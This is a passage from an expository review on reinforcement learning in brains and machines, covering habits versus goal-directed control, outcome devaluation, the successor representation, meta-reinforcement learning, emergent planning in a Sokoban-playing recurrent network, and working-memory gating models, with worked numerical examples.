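Daw and colleagues explain these results with their proposal that habits are model-free and goal-directed actions model-based. Suppose that pressing a lever yields food 90% of the time and that the food is worth 1. A model-free agent keeps one number for the lever, Q, and after each press moves it a little towards the reward r that followed:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

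where α is a small learning rate. The rewards average 0.9, so Q settles near 0.9. A model-based agent stores the chance of food and the worth of food separately, and multiplies them when it has to choose:

0.9 × 1 = 0.9

During training, the two agents give the lever the same value. The experimenter then makes the food worthless while the lever is out of reach. The model-based agent computes 0.9 × 0 = 0 and has no reason to press. The model-free agent still has its stored value of 0.9, because it has not pressed the lever since the food became worthless and the stored value does not record which food produced it.

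Daw and colleagues add that a model-free agent can learn, by eating the devalued food, that the final state of having the food is now worth less. But it cannot apply this knowledge to the lever until it presses again and experiences the consequence.

A model-free agent's stored value for pressing, Q, falls during the test because the presses no longer produce food. If the learning rate α is 0.1, Q drops from 0.9 to 0.81 after one unrewarded press and to about 0.53 after five. But it falls in the same way when the food has not been devalued. The evidence for goal-directed action is therefore a difference in pressing between the devalued and non-devalued cases, which a purely model-free agent should not show.

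A brain might keep both methods because they make different errors. Model-based control searches through a tree of possible consequences. It uses experience efficiently, since a new fact about any step immediately affects the value of every action that leads there. But each step of the search takes time and can introduce mistakes. A stored value is quick to look up but takes many repetitions to become accurate. Daw and colleagues propose that the brain tracks how uncertain each method's estimate is and uses the more certain one.

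In the simulations, search is more certain than the stored value early in training, but the stored value becomes more certain for a single well-practised lever. Search remains more certain at the food tray because there are fewer steps to work through. It also remains more certain with two actions and two foods, because the agent's experience is spread across more possibilities. Both systems allow for changes in the task by gradually giving old experience less weight, so in these cases the stored values never become accurate enough to be preferred over search.

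The simulations match the pattern in the animal data, but Daw and colleagues did not try to match the actual rates of pressing. The results also depend on assumptions about how much error a search introduces and how often tasks change. Daw and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence about where or how the brain would compare the uncertainties. They predict that a demanding task, such as remembering a sample and matching it after a delay, should make an animal search less and rely more on stored values. If so, filling an animal's working memory could make it less goal-directed in the instrumental sense, even though the task requires more cognitive control.

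### A learner that passes one test and fails another

An agent can pass outcome devaluation without searching ahead. The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, stores how often each later state is likely to follow an action. If M(a, s) is the expected number of later visits to state s after action a, with distant visits counting for less, and u(s) is the present worth of that state, then the value of the action is

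V(a) = Σ M(a, s)u(s)

where the sum runs over all the states. For the lever, ignoring the discount for delay, M(press, food) is 0.9. When the food becomes worthless, the agent changes u(food) from 1 to 0, and the value of pressing falls to 0 without another press. O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020), in *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum of Habitual to Controlled Processing*, note that such a learner is otherwise much like a model-free one, although it uses information about outcomes.

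The successor representation has a weakness when the route to the outcome changes. Suppose the food is still good, but the experimenter blocks the tray so that the rat cannot reach the pellets, and lets the rat discover this beside the tray, away from the lever. An agent that searches ahead combines the two steps: pressing still delivers a pellet with probability 0.9, but the chance of reaching a delivered pellet is now 0, so pressing is worth 0.9 × 0 × 1 = 0. An agent that uses the successor representation still predicts that pressing leads to food 0.9 times on average, and it has to press and follow the sequence through before it can correct this.

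| Learner | Value of pressing after training | After the food becomes worthless | After the tray is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored reward value | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Successor representation | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Search with a model | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

Contingency degradation may not expose this failure, because the animal usually keeps acting during the test and so gives a successor representation new experience to learn from. To expose the failure, the change has to happen where the animal cannot experience it through the action, as at the blocked tray.

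The successor-representation agent and the searching agent both learn where actions lead by comparing the states they expected with the states that followed. This comparison is a learning signal in addition to reward, so strictly speaking, neither agent learns from reward alone. The argument from stored values is sound for an agent that learns only values or response tendencies. It leaves open the possibility that a flexible network trained by reward comes to represent outcomes internally because this helps it earn more reward.

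### Agency without a wanted outcome

Philosophers have asked whether systems that learn from reward act or only respond. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, starts from Fred Dretske's theory that a system acts if it has learned to produce an output when it is in some internal state, and has learned this partly because the state is correlated with a feature of the environment. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition, because its visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are present and pecking in that state has been rewarded.

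Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, would also qualify. It learned to output "panda" when its internal activity correlated with pictures of pandas, yet it pursues no goal. In training, AlexNet received the correct label for each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. A reinforcement learner's outputs do affect its later inputs, and it learns to produce outputs that lead to later reward. Butlin calls this instrumental behaviour and adds it as a condition for agency.

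In an example of the kind Butlin uses, an agent can take 0.2 at once, which ends the run, or go without reward to a second room where its next action earns 1. The learning rate is 0.5, the discount factor is 0.9, and all values start at zero. When the agent first earns the 1, the value of that last action rises to 0.5. The next time it enters the second room, the prediction error for going there is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so the value of going there rises to 0.225. This is already more than the immediate 0.2, so the agent now gives up the small reward, having earned a larger one by doing so before.

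Butlin's sense of "instrumental" is weaker than the one in the devaluation experiments. A rat that presses a lever out of habit, for food it no longer wants, still behaves instrumentally in his sense, because pressing became frequent through its good effects. Butlin identifies the goal by how the behaviour was learned, whereas the devaluation test identifies it by which outcome the animal values now.

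Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, also recognises a more demanding form of agency. Artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, but those that use a model of the environment to search forward can do what "may reasonably be called action for reasons". This distinction is close to the one Daw and colleagues draw between stored values and search. An agent that fails an outcome devaluation test may therefore do more than react, but on Butlin's account this does not show that it can act for reasons.

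### Goals that come before the stimulus

In *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014) argue more broadly that theories of dopamine and reward treat an organism as merely receiving rewards and punishments, with behaviour that sums up its past reinforcement. Laboratory experiments encourage this view because experimenters usually try to replace participants' own goals with the goal of the task, then record how they respond to stimuli. Experimenters therefore tend to underestimate how much goals drive behaviour outside the laboratory.

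O'Reilly and colleagues extend the complaint to model-based control. In the usual account, an agent considers an action, predicts its consequences and evaluates them. They think that people mostly start with the result they want and reason backwards to the actions that would bring it about. One advantage is that working backwards can avoid a forward search that quickly becomes unmanageable. With ten possible actions at each of six steps, there are a million sequences to consider going forwards, but only 64 going backwards if the agent knows just two ways of reaching each state. The saving disappears if as many routes lead into each state as lead out of it.

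They define a goal as a representation that links an outcome the agent cares about, a way of perceiving progress towards it, and a plan of action. They divide mental life into two states. During goal selection, the brain weighs benefits and drawbacks carefully. Once a goal is engaged, progress towards it releases dopamine and dominates the agent's sense of value, so someone may play solitaire for hours despite having first weighed up which game to play.

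This makes outcome devaluation harder to interpret. An agent that keeps working for something no longer worth having might be acting from habit, or it might be committed to a goal it has not reconsidered. Interrupting the agent and making it choose again would distinguish the two, because a committed agent should then weigh the outcome's present value, while a habitual one should keep working.

The theory starts from openly anecdotal questions, including why O'Reilly cannot stop organising his children's Lego. The accompanying computer model shows that the proposed mechanism can work, but not that brains use it. The paper still matters to the dispute because it comes from the school that built PBWM and because it treats goals as something a theory of reward has to add.

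### Habits that do not depend on reward

The mapping by Daw and colleagues has also met objections from researchers who accept the difference between habits and goals. Kevin Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without values*, return to an older idea that a habit grows through repetition, whether or not the action has good results. In their model, the agent strengthens whatever action it has just taken. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* uses the same kind of learning rule, which for an action that the agent repeats can take the form

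H ← H + α(1 − H)

where H is the strength of the habit. With α at 0.1, a habit that starts at zero reaches 0.65 after ten repetitions and 0.96 after thirty. The rule contains no reward, so devaluing the outcome cannot change H. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reports that this curve, steep at first and then flatter, agrees with how people rate the growth of their own habits.

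Reward still affects which habits form, because a goal-directed system chooses rewarding actions and the habit system copies them. In *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues simulate an agent choosing between action A, which earns a reward half the time, and action B, which earns nothing. After 1,000 trials, the two actions swap reward rates. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is better, but the habit system keeps favouring A until the agent has chosen B consistently for some time. A weighted combination of the two systems determines each choice, and the goal-directed system gains weight after the swap.

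Miller and colleagues also argue from anatomy. Damage to particular brain regions can impair either habits or goal-directed actions fairly selectively, as the lesions in rats show. But signals that correspond to model-free and model-based learning overlap much more, mostly in regions that support goal-directed behaviour. They therefore assign both kinds of reinforcement learning to the goal-directed system and habits to a system that ignores value.

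Some studies of people support the idea that repetition builds habits. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* reports modelling evidence that people acquire habitual sequences only through repetition, and that the strength of a habit depends on how often they have performed it. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* finds that people tend to repeat past actions regardless of reward. But it distinguishes this bias from the associations that devaluation studies usually find, so the bias may contribute to habits without explaining why an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever.

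Experiments on hunger in rats are harder to explain with the repetition account. Rats that have learned to press for pellets while hungry do not press less when well fed unless they have first eaten the pellets in that state. After long training, eating the same amount while well fed no longer reduced their pressing. This was because the rats had eaten many more pellets while hungry, not because they had practised pressing more. When the experimenters gave overtrained rats more pellets while well fed, the rats pressed less. They apparently still represented the outcome but needed more evidence that its worth had changed. The theory of Daw and colleagues can accommodate this, since experience with an outcome makes the searching system more certain and helps it regain control.

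If habits ignore value, reward does not quite build them. It selects actions, and repetition makes those actions habitual. But a model-free agent still fails to adjust to outcome devaluation, because its stored value for the lever stays at 0.9 after the food has lost its worth, wherever in the brain a theorist places that value. In an artificial agent with an ordinary actor-critic rule, the failure comes from the stored values and response tendencies, which repetition does not change once the prediction error is zero.

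Miller and colleagues also discuss a definition in which working memory counts for more. It comes from Karl Friston and colleagues, who distinguish agents that act on beliefs about hidden states from those that respond directly to stimuli. Their simulated maze resembles the corridor, except that the agent has to choose to go to the cue. An agent without beliefs goes straight to an arm, while an agent with beliefs looks at the cue first. If the food stays in the same place for long enough, the agent with beliefs stops checking the cue, and a simple habit can take over. The corridor agent's stored bit resembles such a belief and has the same limitation, since it holds no information about the food's current value.

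### Whether people learn by updating reward values

Much of the evidence for stored values in people comes from tasks in which they learn by trial and error which responses earn points. Collins and Frank, in *Within- and across-trial dynamics of human EEG*, describe two parallel processes: working memory, which makes information available immediately but takes effort, and reinforcement learning, which is slow and reliable and builds habits. They recorded electrical activity from the scalp and found that the two cooperate, with working memory contributing to the expectations that reinforcement learning uses. A fast learner's small prediction errors may therefore reflect working memory as well as a gradually learned value.

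Collins (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) goes further and explains human reward learning as a combination of working memory and habit. If the habit part works as Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig propose, human performance on these tasks is no longer good evidence that people store reward values.

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, also question the standard models. They replaced parts of an interpretable learning model with artificial neural networks, which can take almost any form, and tested which parts they needed to predict a large set of human choices. The models that predicted choices well needed separate, flexible memory variables that keep a rich record of the past, rather than just a few running estimates of reward. This favours the gating school's emphasis on memory as a description of people,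 though a rich memory of past rewards may still leave out what those rewards are worth now.

### An actor that receives predictions

The gating school replies that a model-free learner can serve goals if it receives the right inputs. In their 2020 paper, O'Reilly and colleagues see no principled reason to deny such a system information about hunger or current goals. Their model has four parts. A proposer takes the current situation and goal and suggests one plan. A predictor estimates the plan's outcome and possible reward. The actor, which represents the basal ganglia, then accepts or rejects the plan, and if it rejects the plan, the proposer suggests another. The critic trains the actor, as in PBWM.

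The actor in this arrangement can learn about outcomes instead of levers or corridors. Suppose reward has trained it to accept plans whose predicted outcome matches the current goal and reject the others. The agent then eats its fill of peanuts, and its goal changes to chocolate. When the proposer suggests the left arm of the corridor, the predictor predicts peanuts, and the actor rejects the plan although it has never rejected that arm before. An agent with a model-free actor can therefore, in principle, pass an outcome devaluation test. This works only if the goal changed during training, because an actor trained with a single goal can earn reward without taking the goal into account.

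O'Reilly and colleagues simulated a version of this with ten situations and four goals, rewarding the model when the result of its plan matched its current goal. The proposer slowly learned to match plans to goals better than chance, and they count this as goal-directed behaviour from model-free computation. As its first suggestions improved, the model considered fewer plans and responded faster. They interpret this as a habit forming without a separate habit circuit. The full model generalised beyond its training less well than a version without the proposer, as one would expect if it had formed habits.

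In their reply, O'Reilly and colleagues concede the main claim of the opposing view, that model-free systems without goals as inputs "can only produce habitual behavior". They also call the predictor "very much 'model-based'", so the part of the model that supplies knowledge of outcomes is not model-free. The simulation gave the model its goals and left out the outer loop that is supposed to decide when prediction is worth the effort. They leave for later work whether the model can explain why habits are insensitive to value.

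The remaining disagreement is about where the predictor comes from. If it learns by comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones, the agent has a learning signal besides reward. Alternatively, reward alone could lead a recurrent network to develop its own predictor.

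## The case that a recurrent network trained on reward learns to plan

O'Reilly and colleagues had to build a predictor into their model. On the third view, a recurrent network trained by a model-free rule can develop its own predictor, because an agent that predicts well earns more reward.

### A learner inside a trained network

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained a recurrent network with an actor-critic rule on a long series of related tasks. At each step the network received its previous action, the resulting reward and any observation. Each episode began with a new task and a cleared memory. After training, they froze the weights and tested the network on new tasks, so any improvement within an episode had to come from the network's activity. They call this meta-reinforcement learning, because slow learning from reward over thousands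 of episodes produces a network that itself learns quickly from reward.

Their simplest task was a two-armed bandit, a choice between two options that each give a reward of 1 with some unknown probability. The probabilities differed between episodes but stayed fixed for the 100 choices within each. After 20,000 training episodes, the network, with its weights frozen, lost less reward to bad choices than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, though more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. The result averages the best five of 100 training settings, so it shows what the method can achieve rather than its typical performance. Without the reward as an input, the network performed at chance. Reward therefore changes the weights during training and, within an episode, provides evidence about which option is better.

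The network can also learn to give up immediate reward for information. In another task, it made five choices among eleven options. One of the first ten options gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave between 0.1 and 1, and the exact amount indicated which of the ten gave 5. A random choice among the ten earns 1.4 on average, against 0.55 for the eleventh. But an agent that starts with the eleventh can then earn 5 on each of the other four choices, for an average total of 20.55, while one that tries the ten in turn until it finds the 5 averages 11. The trained network chose the eleventh option first and then the one that gave 5.

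In 2018 Wang and colleagues proposed that the prefrontal cortex is a recurrent network trained on reward. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes later evidence from Hattori and colleagues, who used a task in which the better option changes. Learning from one session to the next relied on changes to synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on recurrent activity there.

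Wang and colleagues used an LSTM, which has gates of its own, so these results do not show that a network can do without gates. They disagree with the gating school mostly about how the gates learn. PBWM relies on a dopamine-like signal, whereas the LSTM is trained by backpropagation, which computes how each gate affected later actions, starting from an error based on reward instead of a correct answer.

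### What the series of tasks contributes

The strategy a network learns to use within an episode depends on its training tasks. In some of the bandits, the two options' reward probabilities always added up to 1, so if one option gave a reward 90% of the time, the other did so 10% of the time. Networks trained on these linked bandits did better on them than networks trained on independent ones, because every reward carried information about both options. They did worse on independent bandits, where the same inference is wrong.

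Wang and colleagues also adapted a 1949 experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. He let monkeys choose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food, for several trials before he replaced the pair. After much practice, the monkeys needed only one trial with each new pair to learn which object covered the food, whether or not their first choice was right. The trained network did the same with pairs of photographs that had not appeared in training. However, only 43% of training runs reached top performance with the best settings, and only 26% did with a simpler version of the network.

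In these experiments the network has to learn the rule itself, but the designer chooses the rule that all the tasks share. A network trained on a single pair of photographs could get as much reward by learning which photograph is rewarded as by learning the rule, so its training would not favour learning anything about new pairs.

### The two-step task

Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task in 2011 to distinguish choice by stored values from choice by search. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, the agent chooses between two actions, which we can call A and B, and then arrives in one of two states, blue or green. Action A leads to blue 75% of the time and to green 25% of the time, and B does the reverse. In each episode, one state pays 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the agent has to find out which is which. If blue is the better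 state, the value of A is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and the value of B is 0.30.

Trials with a rare transition distinguish the two methods. Suppose the agent chooses A, makes the rare transition to green, and gets a reward. If it stores one value for each action, it becomes more likely to choose A again. If it uses a model of the transitions, it switches to B, because green now looks like the better state and B usually leads there. Researchers therefore measure how often an agent repeats its first choice after each combination of transition and reward. They classify the behaviour as model-free if only the reward affects how often the agent repeats its choice, and as model-based if the reward's effect depends on whether the transition was common or rare.

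The network's choices fitted the model-based pattern, even though it was trained with a model-free rule. Wang and colleagues call this surprising but note that the pattern could have other explanations.

One of these comes from Akam, Costa and Dayan, who pointed out in *Simple plans or sophisticated habits?* (2015) that a model-free learner can produce the same pattern if it remembers what happened on the last trial. It can treat the last state and reward as part of its current situation and learn a fixed response to each combination. The table shows what each kind of agent tends to do after choosing A.

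| Last trial | Stored value for each action | Search with a model | Fixed response to the last outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A led to blue, reward | A | A | blue paid: A |
| A led to blue, no reward | B | B | blue did not pay: B |
| A led to green, reward | A | B | green paid: B |
| A led to green, no reward | B | A | green did not pay: A |

The last two columns agree in every row. Ordinary reward learning can find the four responses because each earns more than its alternative. For example, after a single reward in green, with no other evidence, green is the better state with probability 0.9. Choosing B then earns 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.66 on average, and choosing A earns 0.34. An agent that uses these responses makes no predictions when it chooses. Like the corridor agent with its two rules, it responds to a situation that is partly held in its memory.

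The objection applies to the 2016 experiment because A and B led to the same states with the same probabilities in every episode, so four fixed responses would always have worked. Changing the transitions makes the test harder. If A begins to lead mostly to green, the four responses become wrong, while an agent that searches with an updated model changes its choices at once. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2023) used a version with such reversals, each announced by a cue. It also cites the 2018 work by Wang and colleagues as showing that genuinely model-based computation can develop in a recurrent network. But if the reversals are frequent and announced, an agent could learn eight responses instead of four. Choices alone are weak evidence of planning when a short list of responses can cover the whole task.

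### Plans inside a Sokoban network

Sokoban is too large for such a list. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent sees the whole board, so it does not have to remember a cue as it does in the corridor. A recurrent network can instead use its memory to keep working on a plan from one move to the next.

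In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues trained such a network with a model-free actor-critic rule. It has three layers of LSTM cells, each with a position for every square of the board, and runs through all three layers three times before each move. Guez and colleagues argued that the network plans, because it learned from relatively little data, coped with different numbers of boxes and solved more levels when given extra thinking steps, in which the experimenter shows it the first board repeatedly before letting it move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy and found that six thinking steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. A complicated set of learned rules of thumb might show similar effects, so later researchers looked inside the network.

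Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that an agent plans if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and uses them to guide its actions. Their definition does not require a separate world model. They looked for plans with linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side. These probes did much better than probes that received only the board, and their predictions across all squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

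A probe may find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plans. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally took the short one. Along the short route, they added to the network's activity the pattern that a probe reads as "never". At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for a move in that direction. Changing the third layer this way made the agent walk the long way in 98.8% of tests, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. In levels with two routes for a box, the agent pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of tests, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. Changing the first layer instead worked in 56.2% of the box tests.

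Extra thinking time also improved the plans. When Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for five steps, the probes predicted its later behaviour more accurately as the network kept computing. They also found that, among copies of the network saved during the first part of training, those with more accurate plans gained more from thinking time, as one would expect if the network uses that time to improve its plan.

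Bush and colleagues ran the interventions on levels they had made for the purpose, while Taufeeque and colleagues used standard hard levels and found a smaller effect. Changing the activity that represents a box's next direction changed what the agent did in 49.3% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted a case as a success if any of the three other directions worked, excluding directions that would obviously trap the box. Changing the activity that represents the agent's own direction worked in only 7.1% of cases. The plan therefore seems to consist mainly of routes for the boxes, from which the network works out where the agent must walk. These routes extend far ahead, since a probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened.

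Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually at the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. They think that training encourages these circles because they give the network time to improve its plan. The decoded plans were less accurate when the circles began, with a score of 51% against 68% at comparable moments, and they improved faster during the circles. Giving the network six thinking steps before its first move removed about 75% of the early circles.

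### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plans to particular parts of the network. Its three layers contain 96 channels, each a map of the board. In 59 of these, called path channels, activity at a square means that a box or the agent there will move in a certain direction. Some path channels combine several directions. When the experimenters erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the success rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by only 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to 37 path channels chosen at random.

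The connections between path channels show how a route grows. If a channel for "right" is active at a box's square, the connections activate that channel one square to the right, where the push would take the box. Repeating this step extends the route forwards from the box, and other connections extend routes backwards from the targets. An obstacle produces negative activity, which spreads back along the route and erases its last few steps so that a different route can develop. If two routes conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

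These connections represent how a push changes a box's position, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned model of the game. The connections are the best evidence that reward can produce a predictor, because nobody trained the network to predict the next board. The team also found similar connections in four other networks it trained separately.

Researchers disagree about whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues think it does, because it extends several routes at once and seems to replace bad ones after evaluating them. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues reported, with low confidence, that it does not search in the sense of predicting the value of several plans and choosing the best. They had looked for a signal of each plan's value and found none. The later work suggests how both observations could be correct. Routes compete, but the strength of their activity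 may determine which one the network follows, without any explicit comparison of expected rewards.

The designers helped the network in several ways. They trained it on 900,000 different levels, so memorising solutions would have helped little. They rewarded it for each box it put on a target as well as for finishing, so it could receive some reward before solving a whole level. The network's layout also matches the board, and because the same weights apply at every square, a connection that extends a route in one place can extend routes everywhere. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a second game, a small version of Pac-Man, but they say nobody yet knows whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

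The goal of Sokoban also never changes, so the network can earn full reward without representing how much a target is worth. Its ability to plan a route to a target therefore does not show that it would stop pursuing the target if the target lost its value.

### What an agent with many goals must know

An agent that has to reach many different goals may need a world model whatever its design. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a theorem to this effect for environments with a finite number of states, where every state is reachable from every other and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the full state and has at least two actions. Each goal is given to it as an input and is either a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ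 times that of the best possible agent.

Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.75 for n = 2, which is too large to be useful, but about 0.11 for n = 51. An agent that can handle longer sequences must therefore contain a more accurate model.

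The proof recovers the probabilities by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose that pressing a lever delivers food with an unknown probability. The agent must press it ten times, and can succeed either by getting food at most r times or by getting it more than r times. It has to commit to one of these, and Richens and colleagues show how to infer its choice from its actions. If the lever works 30% of the time, the chance of getting food at most twice is 0.38, and at most three times, 0.65. The best agent therefore chooses "more than r" when r is 2 and "at most r" when r is 3. From this switch alone, an observer can infer that the lever works between about 26% and 35% of the time. With a hundred presses, the range would be about one percentage point wide. A less capable agent may switch at a slightly wrong value of r, so the error also depends on δ.

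The argument does not work for an agent with a single goal. If the agent's only goal is to get food from the lever, it should press whether the lever works 90% or 30% of the time, so its policy is the same in both cases. The theorem also does not cover purely myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next step. They need to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues prove separately that nobody can recover the probabilities, even roughly, from such an agent's policy.

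The theorem establishes what a capable agent must contain, but not whether reward will produce one. It is also weaker than the paper's title may suggest, because the agent need not use the model to plan. In principle, an enormous table listing the right action for every goal and situation would contain the model in the theorem's sense. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it does not apply to the corridor.

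Richens and colleagues tested the recovery procedure in a small environment with 20 states and five actions. It worked well on average even for agents that failed completely at some goals, and the recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result does not require an agent to be competent at every goal. A designer mainly needs to train the agent on goals that are varied and long enough, because an agent with one goal can do well without learning how likely its actions are to succeed.

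### Control and habit from one objective

If training can produce a planner, a theory of the brain still has to explain why people and rats also form habits. Moskovitz and colleagues propose that an agent does better on new tasks if it keeps a simple version of its own behaviour and departs from it only when necessary. Their model has two recurrent networks of the same size that receive the same inputs. One produces a default policy, π₀, and the other a control policy, π, which always determines the action. Training maximises

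E[R] − λ[L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

where E[R] is the expected reward under π and λ sets the weight of the two costs. The first cost, L(π₀), measures the complexity of the default policy. The second, L(π | π₀), measures how far the control policy departs from it.

The Stroop task shows how these penalties lead the two networks to take on different roles. Suppose the correct response is "red" and the control network gives it a probability of 0.95. If the default network gives it 0.9, the second penalty is only about 0.02. If the default network responds to a conflicting word and gives "red" a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2. A default network that took account of the task could avoid this penalty, but it would be more complex. When word reading is the more common task, the solution with the lowest total penalty is a default network that always reads the word and a control network that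 overrides it when the task is to name the colour. Moskovitz and colleagues found this division after training, and the two networks disagreed most on conflicting colour-naming trials, where people are slowest.

A navigation task gave a similar result. The agent learned to go to one of two places depending on a cue, and one place was the goal more often. After training, only the control network represented the cue. When the experimenters disabled that network, the agent ignored the cue and went to the more frequent goal.

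The model also reproduces the effect of long training on contingency degradation, the test in which an action no longer affects the reward. Early in training, the control network can change its behaviour quickly. After long training, the default network has copied the rewarded action and the control network is penalised for departing from it, so the action persists for longer. Disabling the default network weakens the effect. This account of habit resembles the repetition account of Kevin Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig, because the default network learns from what the control network does instead of directly from reward. Miller also helped develop this model.

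Results on the two-step task were less clear. With some settings, the control network's choices looked model-based and the default network's looked model-free. In most of the settings Moskovitz and colleagues tried, though, the behaviour was a mixture of the two, as many studies of people also find. The model can therefore fit several patterns of behaviour, which makes it harder to refute with this task.

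Training uses more than reward, since the default network also learns to match the control network and both networks are penalized for complexity. The designers chose to use two networks and set the weights of the penalties. They also decided how often each task appeared, which largely determined what became a habit. Within these limits, the model shows that a division between control and habit can develop through training, even though the two networks start with the same inputs and structure.

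### Whether reward is enough

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton propose that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce most or all of the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social understanding. A squirrel that needs food, for example, has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and deal with other squirrels. On this view, an agent develops such abilities because it would get less reward without them, so nobody needs to design each one separately.

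The theorem of Richens and colleagues partly supports this, since it shows that an agent must know its environment to be widely competent. But they draw a different practical conclusion. Model-free training was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid the difficulty of learning a world model. If a general agent has to learn one anyway, they argue, there is a good case for designing agents to learn it directly.

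In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Peter Vamplew and colleagues object to representing reward as a single number. An animal has several needs, and their importance changes. An agent that learns separately how well its actions serve each need can adjust as soon as the priorities change, but a total score does not record which need an outcome served. This objection is similar to the one about stored values. A recurrent network might overcome it if the priorities changed often during training and the network could detect the changes, because it would then earn more reward by keeping track of different outcomes.

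Whether reward is enough therefore depends heavily on what "sufficiently rich" means. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee that an agent will learn within any particular amount of experience. An environment may make an ability valuable but give an untrained agent almost no guidance towards learning it, as the corridor does with memory.

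## How much reward alone teaches a network to remember

An untrained agent in the corridor gains nothing from storing the cue until it has learned to use it, and it cannot learn to use a cue it has not stored. The gating school holds that reward can still teach the agent both to store the cue and to use it. The school's models and a recent study of recurrent networks show how far this is true.

### How the circle can break

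What an untrained memory stores affects how much reward alone can teach. The corridor agent in the earlier example could set its bit to the wrong value, so reward did not favour acting on the bit. In most gating models, a memory slot holds a copy of something the agent has observed, so the cue is correct if it is still in memory.

Let p be the probability that the cue is still in memory at the junction, and u the probability that the agent then turns the right way. If it has lost the cue, it guesses. Its expected reward is

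½(1 − p) + pu = ½ + p(u − ½)

At the start u is ½, so keeping the cue more often would not raise the reward, and the reward cannot yet train the gate. But using the cue better raises the reward in proportion to p, so the agent can learn to turn correctly from the runs in which it happened to keep the cue. As soon as u exceeds ½, keeping the cue more often also raises the reward.

How quickly this happens depends on p, which can be tiny. If an untrained gate opens half the time, the cue enters memory with probability ½ and survives each later observation with probability ½. With three observations between the cue and the junction, p is 1/16, and with ten it is 1/2,048. If the gate instead opens one time in ten, p for the longer corridor rises to 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 1/29. PBWM's designers therefore give it a substantial head start by closing the gate by default.

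### What trains the memory in the brain models

PBWM's cortical layers also learn by association and from output errors. A network that receives the correct response after each trial should learn to use a stored item faster than one that receives only a signal of success or failure. PBWM's success on the 1-2-AX task, in which the response to a letter depends on an earlier digit, therefore does not show what reward alone could have taught it.

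In *Learning to use Working Memory in Partially Observable Environments through Dopaminergic Reinforcement* (2008), Todd, Niv and Cohen made the same complaint and built a simpler model to address it. Their model has a critic, an actor that chooses the response, and a separate actor for each memory slot. At every step, each memory actor either keeps its slot's contents or replaces them with the current symbol. The only learning signal is a single reward prediction error, which trains the critic and all the actors.

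The model relies on eligibility traces, fading marks on the agent's recent choices. A prediction error changes each marked choice in proportion to the strength of its mark. Each mark is multiplied by γλ at every step, where λ sets how long the marks last. Todd and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.94. If λ is 0.9, a gating choice made five steps ago still receives about 43% of the correction, and one made twenty steps ago about 4%. If λ is 0, only the latest choice changes.

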